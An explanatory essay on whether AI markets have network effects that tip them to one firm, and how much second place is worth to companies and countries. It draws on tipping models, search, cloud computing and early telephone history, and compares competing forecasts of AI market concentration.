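# Does AI Have Network Effects, and Is a Strong Second Place Enough?

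## What network effects are and when a market tips to one firm

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to explain telephones, computers and video recorders, and later used it to explain why one or a few firms dominate social networking, online marketplaces and other internet businesses. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, regulators and investors have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) will follow the same course. If it does, the leading firm or country can expect to take most of the market, and its closest rival may end up with very little. If leads in AI depend on other things, such as the cost of building a model, a strong second place could be worth a great deal. Answering the question requires careful definitions, because several advantages of size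 look alike but behave differently once a rival appears.

### The telephone

A telephone is useless if only one person has one. Ten owners can make 45 connections, and an eleventh adds ten more, one to each existing owner. The newcomer considers only their own benefit and ignores what the other ten gain. Economists call this kind of side effect an externality.

In 1974, Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Labs, published the analysis on which most later work builds. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) explains its simplest case. Each person would pay up to some amount w for a service that the whole population had joined, and proportionally less for a smaller one, so half of w if half the population subscribes. If w is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population and the price is 0.16, the network can sustain itself with either 80% or 20% of the population. When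 80% subscribe, the service is worth its price to anyone whose w is at least 0.2, which is 80% of people. When 20% subscribe, it is worth its price only to people whose w is at least 0.8, which is 20% of them.

The smaller network, with 20% of the population subscribed, is unstable. If a few subscribers leave, the service loses value for those who remain, and more leave until none are left. If a few people join, the service gains value and more join until 80% have subscribed. The 20% threshold is the critical mass, and a new service has to reach it, perhaps with free trials or a low introductory price. Above a price of 0.25 no network survives, even though three-quarters of the population would pay more than that for a service everyone had joined. A network effect can therefore make a useful product fail even when it has no competitors.

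*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) brought rival firms into the theory. It distinguished direct network effects from indirect ones. In a direct network effect, users benefit from contact with one another, as on the telephone. In an indirect one, a large number of users attracts complements, which are other products that make the first one more useful. For example, a buyer wants a popular personal computer because programmers write more software for it, even if the buyer has no wish to talk to its other owners.

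They also saw that the relevant network may include more than one firm's customers. Any stereo record would play on any brand of stereo phonograph, so a maker that outsold its rivals did not gain a wider selection of records. Quadraphonic discs, a four-channel format, worked only on players that used the same technology, so the owners of each system formed a separate network. How far a network reaches depends on whether products work together, and much of the fighting in such markets has been over compatibility.

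### Other advantages of size

If the leading product depends on a network effect, a rival's perfect copy, sold at the same price but starting with no customers, would be nearly worthless. A copy of Facebook, for example, would be of little use with nobody else on it. Four other advantages are often mistaken for network effects, and the copy would fare differently against each of them.

Economies of scale exist when average cost falls as output rises, usually because a firm spreads a large fixed cost over more sales. An obvious case in AI is the foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once at high cost and then adapts to many uses. Customers would happily accept a rival's copy of such a model, but the rival would have to recover the same training cost from far fewer sales. People have long confused economies of scale with network effects. In *The Telephone War*, a study of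 the American telephone business between 1894 and 1920, Mueller (1989) argues that scale economies did not decide the rise of the Bell monopoly, and that subscribers' wish for one system on which they could reach everybody mattered far more than any saving in cost.

In a data feedback loop, usage produces data that improves the product, which attracts more usage. A copy of the leader's product would do well at first but fall behind as the leader kept learning from more users. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, divides such loops by who benefits. In across-user learning, data from some users improves the product for all, as when a search engine learns from millions of searches which results people want. The engine keeps what it learned from people who have since left, whereas a telephone network loses value when subscribers leave.

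Within-user learning means that data from one user improves the product for that user only, as when a music service learns one listener's taste. A listener who leaves has to start again elsewhere, so leaving becomes harder with every month of use. Hagiu thinks both kinds of loop are usually easier to overcome than a true network effect, because a challenger can buy data, use public data or write a better algorithm, but cannot buy a network of users like Facebook's.

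A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing provider. It would keep existing customers from moving to an identical rival product, but first-time customers would have no reason to avoid the rival. The classified-advertising site Craigslist is a good test of network effects because its users face almost no switching costs. They have no ratings to lose and don't need an account. Yet Craigslist took in about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees, according to figures Hagiu cites. Buyers and sellers stay because the other group is there, and the two groups have no way to agree to leave together. Users who already know one another, such as people on a video call, can agree to meet somewhere else.

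A product can also win simply because it is better, in which case an equally good copy would compete with it on equal terms. Such a quality lead lasts until somebody matches it. AI may be unusual in that better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, a process known as capability feedback. If this feedback is strong, a developer's quality lead could widen without any help from customers, and the outcome might look much like that of a network effect.

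### How a small lead becomes the whole market

A market tips when a small lead grows until one firm holds nearly the whole market. A market is called winner-take-all when one firm ends up with nearly all sales or profits, and winner-take-most when a very few firms do. A network effect alone does not guarantee either outcome, and a small model shows how strong it has to be.

Two services, A and B, charge the same price, and each user picks one. Service A's quality is higher by q. Users also have personal preferences, which are spread evenly from −t, for the person who likes B most, to t, for the person who likes A most. Each service gives its users a network benefit equal to n times its market share, so n is the benefit when everyone uses the same service. A user chooses A when q, their personal preference, and A's network benefit minus B's add up to more than zero.

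Let t be 10 and q be 1, so that A's quality lead is small compared with the spread of tastes. With no network effect, n is 0 and everyone whose leaning is above −1 chooses A. That covers 11 of the 20 units between −10 and 10, or 55% of users.

Now let n be 6. A's lead of 55 to 45 gives it a network bonus of 6 × 0.10, or 0.6, and this wins over users who leaned slightly too far towards B before. They amount to another 3% of the market. Their arrival raises the bonus again, which brings in a further 1.8%, and so on. Each round is 60% as large as the one before, because that is the ratio of n to t. The original 5 points of lead over an even split grow to 12.5 points, and the market settles with A at 62.5%. Adding up the rounds for any n below t gives a short formula:

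A's share = 1/2 + q / (2(t − n)), up to a maximum of 100%.

The difference t − n sits at the bottom of the fraction, so the share climbs slowly at first and then very fast.

| Network benefit (n) | Size of each round relative to the last | A's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no further rounds | 55% |
| 6 | 60% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% |
| 12 | 120% | 100%, or 0% if users expect B to win |

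A's quality lead is the same in every row, yet the competitor's share falls from a quarter of the market to nothing between n = 8 and n = 9. We therefore can't tell whether a market will tip just from the fact that it has network effects, since nearly every market has some.

Once n exceeds t, each round is larger than the last, and the formula no longer describes where the market settles. The outcome then depends on what users expect. Suppose n is 12 and everybody expects B to win. By choosing A, the user who likes it most would gain 10 from taste and 1 from quality but give up a network benefit of 12. That user therefore joins B, and so does everyone else, since they have even less reason to choose A. The worse service takes the whole market, as expected. If everybody had expected A to win, A would have won. The dividing line is an expected share of 25% for A, which plays the same role as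 the critical mass in Rohlfs's telephone network.

The worse service can win only if n is greater than t + q, which is 11 in this example. When n is between 9 and 11, the market tips, but always to the better service, so tipping does not necessarily mean that the worse service won.

Katz and Shapiro found the same dependence on expectations in a richer model, in which firms choose how much to produce and buyers decide before they know how large each network will be. They counted an outcome as an equilibrium only if the buyers' forecasts came true. With incompatible products, some forecasts led to a market with several firms and others to a market with one. A firm therefore has good reason to look like the winner early, since buyers will pay more for a product they expect to dominate. If all products worked together, the only equilibrium was one in which the firms divided sales equally.

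The small model leaves out price. In practice B could offset A's quality lead by charging less, but only if A charges for its service. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) lists zero prices, along with network effects and data feedback loops, as a cause of concentration in internet markets after 2000, because a newcomer cannot undercut a free service.

### What weakens tipping

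Varied tastes make tipping less likely. If leanings in the model ran from −20 to 20 instead of −10 to 10, a network benefit of 12 would leave A with about 56% of the market, and neither side could take all of it. Differences in whom people want to reach have a similar effect. Two unconnected telephone companies competed in Louisville, Kentucky, around 1910, and a customer who mostly called the same few streets did not need the larger network. Mueller found that saloons, bowling alleys and billiard halls there strongly favoured the independent company, while churches and private homes divided more evenly.

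Interoperability lets users of one service reach the people on another or use its complements. If each service's users could get half of the network benefit that the other's users create, an n of 12 would behave like an n of 6, and A would again hold 62.5%. Full interoperability would bring A back to 55%. Katz and Shapiro showed that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to want it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

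Multihoming, the use of several competing providers at the same time, lets customers use both networks. It was common for years in the early telephone industry. After Bell's main patents expired in the mid-1890s, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and at their peak, between 1902 and 1907, they had roughly half of America's telephones. For most of the competitive period, Bell and the independents refused to connect their lines, so a business that needed to reach the whole city installed two telephones. Mueller reports that in Philadelphia in 1907 Bell had 95,000 subscribers and its rival 15,000, and that 65% of the rival's subscribers also paid for Bell.

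This arrangement was expensive for some. In Louisville, only about 10% of homes and small neighbourhood shops took both services, compared with 30 to 50% of doctors, coal dealers and other mid-sized users. It also depended on growth. While new subscribers were arriving quickly, a small company could still attract its share of them, and Mueller notes that a minority position was not necessarily fatal. When growth stopped, large gaps began to widen by themselves, as more subscribers moved to the dominant system and fewer remained who could be reached only through the smaller one. Regulators then accepted the monopoly that multihoming had delayed by a couple of decades, in exchange for control over rates.

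Fast product turnover gives customers frequent chances to switch. Schmalensee notes that most of the theory written after 1985 assumed a single, lasting choice, such as that between VHS and Betamax video recorders. Joining a social network is not a lasting commitment, and MySpace lost to Facebook despite its early lead and the network effects that came with it. Schmalensee's other example, smartphone software, has held up less well. In 2011 Apple, Google, Microsoft and RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry, were competing in that market, and because people replaced their phones often, it did not seem that one round of purchases would settle the contest. Microsoft and BlackBerry have since given up their systems, while Apple's and Google's remain. Buyers could switch systems each time they replaced their phones, but they had little reason to choose a phone for which few developers wrote applications.

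### Small events at the start

The model above begins with all users choosing at once, but in real markets they arrive one after another, and the order can matter. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) studied two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Half of the adopters naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version. Each adopter's preferred technology starts out worth 10 to them and the other 8, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value.

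At first people follow their own preferences, and the lead shifts back and forth. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its lead outweighs the preferences of people who would otherwise choose B, and everyone chooses A from then on. With these numbers, a technology that gets ten adoptions ahead takes the market about three times in four, though it is no better than the other. Even an observer who knew everyone's preferences could not have predicted the winner. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, Arthur (1983) describes an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road, might permanently decide which side everyone uses.

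Economists still dispute whether markets lock in inferior standards. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argued that the typewriter keyboard was such a case, while *The Fable of the Keys*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, found virtually no evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. The dispute matters less to a company in second place, which loses just as much whether the winning product is inferior or equally good.

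A more serious limitation here is that nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model. An owner who foresees lock-in will sell below cost to get ahead early and hope to earn the money back later. Most AI developers own their models, so spending and strategy can partly replace chance in deciding which one wins. Developers still have to guess which early lead will matter.

### The layers of the AI supply chain

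"The AI market" is really several markets stacked on one another, and there is no reason why all of them should tip or none. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, count five layers:

- Computing power, chiefly the specialised processors and memory chips that train and run AI models.
- Infrastructure, meaning the data centres and cloud services that rent out this computing power.
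- Data and data tools: the text, images, audio and video from which models learn.
- Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT.
- Applications, the products that people and companies actually use.

These advantages probably differ across chips, cloud services, foundation models and applications. Chips combine enormous fixed costs with an indirect network effect, because programmers write software for the processors most developers already have, which for several years have been Nvidia's. Cloud providers benefit from scale and from the difficulty of moving a company's data and software elsewhere. A foundation model is expensive to train, may learn from its users and may help build its successor, but one person's answers don't directly improve because other people use it too. The advantages of an application depend on the product. A writing assistant serves one person at a time, whereas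 a marketplace where AI agents trade with one another could have network effects as strong as Craigslist's.

Asoni and colleagues, several of whom have advised technology companies including Microsoft on competition cases, observed in June 2025 that most generative AI tools still served individual users and did little to connect them. They also found that the layers of the AI industry nearer the chips were more concentrated than those nearer the customer. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identified 1,246 firms that produce AI products or services in 32 economies. Most of those economies specialised in only a few layers, so a country can be close to the front in one layer and nearly absent from another.

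Frost and colleagues found that large, publicly traded American AI companies each worked in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s, and more recently in three or four. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, were at the frontier of model development, meaning their models were among the most capable at the time, but they sold little computing power or cloud capacity to others. A company that already has cloud customers can bundle its own model with the service they pay for, and so gain share in the model market for reasons that have little to do with the model itself.

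## How much second place is worth in different kinds of market

Second place can become unprofitable long before a market tips. The same small gap in quality can lose the follower a few users or all of them, depending on the strength of the network effect. In the earlier model, where service B is one point worse than A, B keeps 45% of users without a network effect, 37.5% with a network benefit of 6, and none with a benefit of 9.

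### The follower's profit

Suppose customers spend 100 a year in total, and each firm keeps 60% of its sales after running costs such as electricity and support staff. Each firm must also spend 25 a year on building and updating its product, however many customers it has.

| Network benefit (n) | B's share | B's sales minus running costs | B's profit after the fixed cost | A's profit after the fixed cost |
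|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 27 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 37.5% | 22.5 | −2.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 25% | 15 | −10 | 20 |
| 9 | 0% | 0 | −25 | 35 |

The two firms together earn 10 in every row, so the network effect only shifts money from B to A. B breaks even with 41.7% of the market (25 divided by 60), which is its share when n is 4. Tipping requires an n of 9, so B starts losing money at less than half the network effect that would leave it with no customers.

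If B expects to lose 2.5, it will not spend the 25, and A will have the whole market even though more than a third of users would have chosen B. The network effect leaves B with a smaller share, and economies of scale make that share too small to cover the fixed cost. If B has already spent the 25, it does better to stay and collect 22.5 than to leave with nothing, at least until the product needs another 25.

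The result also depends on the size of the market and on running costs. If customers spent 200 instead of 100, a 37.5% share would leave 45 after running costs, well above the fixed cost of 25. Running costs matter more in AI than in most software. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, note that one more copy of a web browser costs almost nothing, whereas every question to an AI model uses computing power and electricity. If customers spent 100 and only 40% of sales remained after running costs, even A's 55% share would not cover the fixed cost. A follower with unusually low running costs, perhaps because it designs its own chips as Google does, could survive on a share too small for another firm.

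### Web search

Microsoft has been a distant second in web search since it launched Bing in 2009. Google's yearly average share of searches worldwide stayed between 89.8% and 92.6% throughout that period, according to StatCounter data in MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026). From January to September 2026, Google had 90.42% and Bing 4.85%. Bing has done better on desktop computers in the United States, where comScore measured its share at 20.7% in September 2015, against Google's 63.9%, according to CNNMoney (2015).

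Google's lead in search probably owes more to two feedback loops than to a direct network effect, since a person searching for a plumber gains nothing directly from other people's searches at that moment. The first loop runs through data. Hagiu counts Google search among the rare products where this loop is naturally strong, because the learning is fully automatic. The second runs through advertisers, who go where the searchers are. An engine with a large share can charge high rates for advertisements and spend the proceeds on engineers and data centres, while CNNMoney called search without market share "a very expensive business". Bing could not undercut Google on price, since both are free to use. Market shares alone do not show how much each loop contributed, or how much Google gained from being the default engine in browsers and phones.

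Bing lost money for years before Microsoft announced its first profit from search in October 2015, on quarterly revenue of just over $1 billion (Matthews, 2015, *Microsoft's biggest gamble is finally making money*). By then Bing was also answering about half of Yahoo's searches and supplying results to Apple's assistant Siri, so it handled more searches than its own site could attract. In the fiscal year ending in June 2026, Microsoft's search advertising revenue rose 9% to $15.2 billion, according to GeekWire. PPC Land notes that this category includes the Copilot assistant and Edge browser as well as Bing, and Microsoft publishes no separate profit figure for it.

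A share of about 5% can bring in so much because the search market is enormous. In the example above, a market worth 1,000 instead of 100 would lower the break-even share from 41.7% to 4.2%, provided the fixed cost stayed at 25. But Microsoft needed six years to get there, funded mostly by sales of Windows and Office. A start-up with the same search engine but no such income would probably have closed.

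### Cloud computing

Followers have done much better in cloud computing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) leads, but its share fell from over 32% in 2021 (Lightwave, *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market*, 2025) to 29% in the third quarter of 2025, when Microsoft had 20% and Google 13% (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). A year later, AWS had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026, using Synergy's data).

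Google Cloud also earns large profits. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, gives its operating income for the third quarter of 2026 as $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion. Its operating margin was 36%, up from 24% a year earlier and close to AWS's 39%. Microsoft does not publish the profit of Azure, its cloud service, but Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion. Google earned this margin in third place, with 16% of cloud spending, whereas Bing had only just stopped losing money when it had a fifth of American desktop searches.

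The difference is mainly that one cloud customer gains little from another. A company's database doesn't run faster when other companies rent servers from the same provider. The largest providers' advantages come mostly from economies of scale and switching costs. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, argues that customers want their AI close to their data, most of which AWS already holds. That helps AWS keep its customers, but it does little to attract companies that store their data elsewhere. Rapid growth has also helped Microsoft and Google. Spending on cloud infrastructure rose 55% in a year to $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so they could expand without taking many customers from AWS, whose own revenue grew 39%.

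Shares shrink quickly further down the list. Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba had about 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic and the data-centre company CoreWeave 2% each. John Dinsdale of Synergy told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that some would merge. High fixed costs have left room for a second and a third cloud company, but perhaps not for a tenth. Microsoft and Google also had the advantage of being able to pay for their early years in cloud out of other businesses, as Microsoft could in search.

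### The early telephone companies

The American telephone industry had a much stronger network effect than search or cloud computing, yet Bell's competitors grew quickly at first. On 1 January 1894, as Bell's patents were expiring, the country had 266,000 telephones and Bell operated 89% of them. By 1 January 1908 there were 6.1 million, of which Bell operated 50% and independent companies the rest, according to purple motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* (2010).

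That half overstates how many people chose the smaller network. The independents began in places where Bell offered no service, so they were the first network there, not the second. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) dates this gap-filling phase to 1894 to 1898, and head-on competition within the same cities to 1898 to 1907.

Mueller argues that the terms on which networks connect can almost decide in advance who wins. An independent telephone company that could not connect to Bell needed enough local subscribers to make a second telephone worth having. One that did connect could survive with few subscribers, since they could call everyone else, but it depended on Bell's lines. In 1913 AT&T, Bell's parent company, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to let independents that did not compete with it use its long-distance network. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 then allowed AT&T to buy competing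 companies under federal supervision. Around the end of 1925, Bell had 12.7 million telephones and the independents connected to it had 4 million, according to Time's *Business* column. The independents still had about a quarter of the connected telephones, but mostly as Bell's local partners.

The independents' earnings are less clear. *The Expansion of the Business*, a chapter of an early telephone history that favours Bell, claims that they never paid the high dividends they had promised. This generalises about thousands of companies with very different fortunes, but the calculation above would predict low returns for a small network with heavy fixed costs.

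Telephone users probably gained more than the investors did. Adjusted for inflation, Bell's revenue per telephone fell by about half between 1894 and 1908, and purple motes attributes most of the fall to lower prices. AT&T denied that competition had contributed. In its 1909 annual report, it compared cities where Bell had a rival with cities where it didn't, and revenue per telephone had fallen about equally in both. The comparison is weak because it left out the many towns that had no telephones in 1894 and got them as the companies raced to expand. A rival could also have entered a Bell-only city at any time, which gave Bell a reason to cut prices there too.

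### Four meanings of "second"

In the debate about AI, "second place" can refer to four different positions, and a network effect threatens them in different ways.

The second firm in the payoff table above is the one with the next-largest sales or profits after the leader. Its nationality doesn't affect the calculation, but it matters a great deal to governments. Microsoft and Google, which are second and third in cloud computing, are both American, so their success gives no other country a strong position. Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, is fifth.

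A country is second at the frontier when its developers build models nearly as good as the leading country's best. China is the usual example. Such a country may have several developers, none of them second in worldwide sales, and it can stay second even if some go bankrupt, as long as others keep the skilled people and computing power.

A follower can be a firm or a country, and its lag is measured here in months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek became the best-known case in December 2024 and January 2025, when it released models that, by its own account, came near the frontier at a small fraction of the usual cost. A six-month lag is a quality deficit like B's. The follower loses few sales if customers care more about price or privacy than about the last bit of capability, but it loses many if a network effect multiplies the deficit.

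Finally, a country may use AI well without building any frontier models, just as most towns in 1908 had telephones but no telephone factory. Such a country has no market share to lose, but a tipped market would still hurt it through higher prices and dependence on a single supplier.

### What firms and countries count

Investors in a firm mostly ask whether second place is profitable, but a product's value may lie in what it does for the firm's other businesses. When Microsoft was trying to catch up with the browser company Netscape in the 1990s, it gave away Internet Explorer. Chan and colleagues explain that Netscape needed revenue from its browser to recover its development costs, while Microsoft could keep earning from Windows. Internet Explorer was worth having even without sales because it protected the much larger Windows business.

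A second-place firm that loses money can still be worth keeping to a country if it holds down the prices that customers there pay. In the earlier case, B loses 2.5 a year. If the leader would raise its prices by 10% without B, customers who now spend 100 would pay 10 more for the same service. A country with 30% of those customers would pay an extra 3, which is more than B's loss, so it would gain by keeping B in business even at public expense. The argument depends on B actually holding prices down, and it weakens if rival governments subsidise their own firms and each has to spend more for the same result.

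Second place is worth more to a country that fears a foreign supplier could cut off access or change the service in a crisis. A somewhat worse domestic model may be worth having even if few customers would choose it in normal times. Chan and colleagues point out that a company able to supply its own computing power can negotiate lower prices even when it buys from others. A government with a usable domestic model could bargain in the same way over prices and terms of access, but only if its threat to switch is credible. A country whose model runs only on imported chips or a rival's cloud is closer to a connected independent of 1925 than to a company with its own complete network.

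### When the lead grows

All of these calculations assume that A's quality lead stays at 1 point. If capability feedback makes the lead grow, second place can lose its value even without a network effect. Suppose n is zero but A's lead rises from 1 to 4. B's share falls from 45% to 30%, and its sales minus running costs fall from 27 to 18, which is too little to cover its fixed costs of 25. B's owners would have expected a small, steady profit if they had looked only at the first year.

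Hagiu describes a similar danger with data feedback loops. As the leading product improves, the challenger eventually stops subsidising its own product to win customers. The leader then no longer has to share the benefits of the improvement through low prices, so customers can end up worse off even though the product they use is better.

A growing gap in capability does not always mean a growing gap in sales. If two models both do a task well enough, such as sorting a company's invoices, customers may choose the cheaper one even if the other is far ahead on harder problems. But military planners and research laboratories may care about those harder problems. As the lead widens, the company in second place could therefore keep a healthy business while its country's security and bargaining power decline.

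## Four views of how the AI market will settle

People who forecast the AI market largely agree on the facts. Frontier models are expensive to train, and developers learn something from their users and use current models to help write the software for the next ones. Forecasters disagree about which of these facts matters most, and so they give four different answers about what a follower can expect. Some hold one view about companies and another about countries.

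### Users and platforms lock the market in

In *The golden opportunity for American AI* (3 January 2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, applied this argument to countries. He wrote that the United States and China were racing to spread their AI to other countries, and that this race mattered even more than controls on chip exports. Given the "potential network effects" of technology markets, he wrote, the race "likely will be won by the fastest first mover".

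Smith's precedent for AI is telecommunications. Western companies such as Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia built the early equipment and set the international standards. Huawei then invested heavily, the Chinese government subsidised its sales, especially in poorer countries, and its products became the backbone of many national networks. By 2020, when the first Trump administration was dealing with the security risks of Huawei's 5G equipment, much of that equipment was already in place. Smith saw early signs that China would repeat this with AI, by offering developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and promising to build them data centres. A country that standardised on a Chinese platform would probably keep relying on it.

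That last step describes a switching cost. A network effect would require Kenya's choice of an American platform to make that platform more attractive to Indonesia as well. This could happen indirectly, if programmers wrote more software for the most widely used platform and more engineers learned to work with it, but Smith doesn't spell this out. *Winning the AI race*, another Microsoft statement, repeats the prediction about first movers without giving network effects as the reason.

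The Huawei story also fits the prediction badly, because Huawei entered the market late, sold cheaply and overtook the companies that had set the standards. Buyers became dependent on their supplier, but an early lead did not protect those companies when customers chose new equipment. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the argument. It was on track to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 fiscal year, and Smith asked the government for light regulation and for export rules that would let American companies expand quickly abroad.

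David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told an audience in Pittsburgh in July 2025 that if American companies had, say, 80% of the world market in five years, "it means we won", according to Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025). If Huawei had 80%, he said, America would have done something very wrong. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reports another occasion, when Sacks applied the 80% to the world's AI computing power. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, defines the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and says that "the metric is market share".

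On this view, technology companies win by getting as many people as possible to build on their products. The government's *AI Action Plan* website says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. Sacks therefore objected to the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to friendly countries, which he thought pushed those countries towards Huawei.

Market share by itself can't show that customers are locked in. American companies might reach 80% simply because their products were better, and lose it when competitors' products improved. Sacks's figure also combines all American companies. In August 2025 he welcomed the fact that five of them were "vigorously competing on frontier models" and that no single one had gained control, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports. He thus expects one country to win the world market without any one of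 its companies winning it. Both can be true if customers become tied to chips and the software written for them, which rival American developers can share, but can still switch easily between models.

Sacks' reaction to a Chinese model in July 2026 suggests that even he did not think lock-in had set in yet. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, had just released Kimi K3, a model near the frontier that cost less than its American rivals. Sacks, who by then had given up the title of AI czar and was co-chairing the president's council of science and technology advisers, called this "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the race by regulating too much, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A cheap and capable newcomer would be much less of a threat to the leading American companies if their customers couldn't easily leave.

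The argument for lock-in among companies is that a lead in users can reinforce itself. The chatbot with the most users receives the most corrections, which its developer can use to improve the next version. Shops, travel agents and software companies connect their services to it first because that is where the customers are, and those services attract more customers. People also get used to the product and stop looking at others. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) mostly doubt that network effects are strong in AI, but they thought OpenAI might have taken a first step in this direction in November 2023, when it let outside companies build their own versions of ChatGPT. No single effect has to be very strong, because moderate effects can produce a lopsided market when customers' tastes differ little, as in the model of the two services.

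If this view is right, a company in second place should expect its share to shrink even if its model is nearly as good as the leader's. It would do best to sell itself early or find a niche that the leader's platform doesn't reach. A country in second place would lose most foreign markets, perhaps for decades, but might keep its own. Even if it lost by Sacks's measure, it could still have a profitable industry. In the earlier example, 20% of a market worth 1,000 leaves 120 after running costs, nearly five times the fixed cost of 25.

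### Only a few firms can afford the frontier

Korinek and Vipra also expect concentration, but their main concern is the cost of building a competitive model. Besides the main training run, a developer has to pay to adapt the model to each kind of use. Large developers can bear this more easily because one model can check code, plan holidays and edit text. Several products then share the cost of the same model, which economists call economies of scope. Korinek and Vipra think data from users also helps to train better models, but is not the main source of improvement.

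The number of developers that can survive depends on whether this cost grows faster than the market. In the earlier example, customers spent 100 a year, which left 60 after running costs. Each firm had a fixed cost of 25, so two firms could survive. If the fixed cost triples to 75 while spending only doubles to 200, the 120 left after running costs can support one firm. If spending quadruples to 400 instead, the 240 left can support three. Korinek and Vipra call the first case, where the fixed cost grows faster, a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They were not sure whether the cost of a frontier model or the revenue it could earn would grow faster.

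Their argument also explains why today's fierce competition may not last. When two firms sell interchangeable products, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the other, until the price covers only the running costs. This is known as Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market for AI models was close to it in September 2024. Customers benefit from the low prices, but no developer earns back what it spent on training. Investors accept the losses because each hopes to own the company that outlasts its rivals. The online platforms of the early 2000s went through similar years of rivalry and heavy losses, until most competitors gave up and the survivors could raise their profits.

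The paper's own history is a reason to be cautious about forecasting how this process will end. When the first draft circulated in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead and most of the market. A year later, the revised paper described a market in which many developers had passed the original GPT-4. Rising costs had not yet kept rivals out, although some start-ups, including Inflection AI, had already handed most of their staff to larger companies.

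Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, also predict a market of a few firms, but they put more weight on control than on cost. They start from a 1986 theory by the economist David Teece about who profits from an invention. In his theory, that depends on whether the inventor can stop others from learning how the invention works, and on complementary assets, the other things a company needs before it can sell the invention. For example, two companies still dominate synthetic insulin sales more than twenty years after the patents on its formulation expired, because they have the brands and distribution.

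Azoulay and colleagues expect AI knowledge to spread because patents protect little of it and engineers change jobs. It can also leak quickly. In early 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved applicants access to its language model, Llama, somebody put the trained parameters online. Within a month, outsiders had produced versions that followed instructions better or needed less computing power. By the end of the year, close to 30% of the language models from start-ups and academic groups were derived from Llama.

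The leak still left newcomers without several assets that Azoulay and colleagues list, including computers for training, systems for serving millions of users, rights to data, and experience with safety and regulation. They therefore expect the owners of these assets to confine most start-ups to applications, much as Apple and Google control the smartphone operating systems on which other companies' apps run. They also list a possible data feedback loop, so they leave more room for lock-in than Korinek and Vipra do, but they considered it too early to say whether it would favour the largest firms.

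They saw one likely way out, in which a "rogue" technology giant would give its models away to weaken its rivals. They had Meta in mind and doubted that its openness would last. In July 2026 Moonshot, a much smaller company than Meta, announced that it would release the parameters of a near-frontier model. Anyone who downloads such a model still needs chips to run it, so free models weaken companies that sell models more than companies that rent out computers.

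The two papers imply that different companies will survive. If money is the main obstacle, any investor with enough of it can fund a leading AI developer. Korinek and Vipra give the example of xAI, which had one of the top-ranked models within a year and a half of Elon Musk founding it in March 2023. If the obstacle is control of scarce assets, companies that already own clouds, devices or office software have the advantage, and even a well-funded start-up may have to depend on one of them.

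A company in second place can do very well under either version if the market is large enough for two. It doesn't lose customers just because the leader is bigger, and once weaker rivals have closed, both companies can charge more. A company is in danger if it is fifth or sixth, or if it is second when the cost of the next model becomes too high for the market to support. A country's prospects depend on whether it is home to one of the survivors or controls something they need, such as advanced chips.

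### Models are close substitutes, so a near follower does well

Asoni and colleagues looked for the forces that had pushed search and social media toward a single dominant company and found them weak or missing in generative AI. They note that chatbot users lack contact with each other, and that it is much harder to build a system that improves itself automatically from long chatbot conversations than from clicks on search results. AI companies also charge for their better models, so a newcomer can compete on price.

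They also point out that leaders in AI have not stayed in the lead. In the 2010s Google looked unbeatable. It owned DeepMind, one of the strongest research laboratories, and its researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI overtook it with ChatGPT, and by late 2024 several others had matched OpenAI. Investors still valued new companies at tens of billions of dollars, which suggests they did not think the contest was over. Most organisations in Asoni and colleagues' survey used more than one model.

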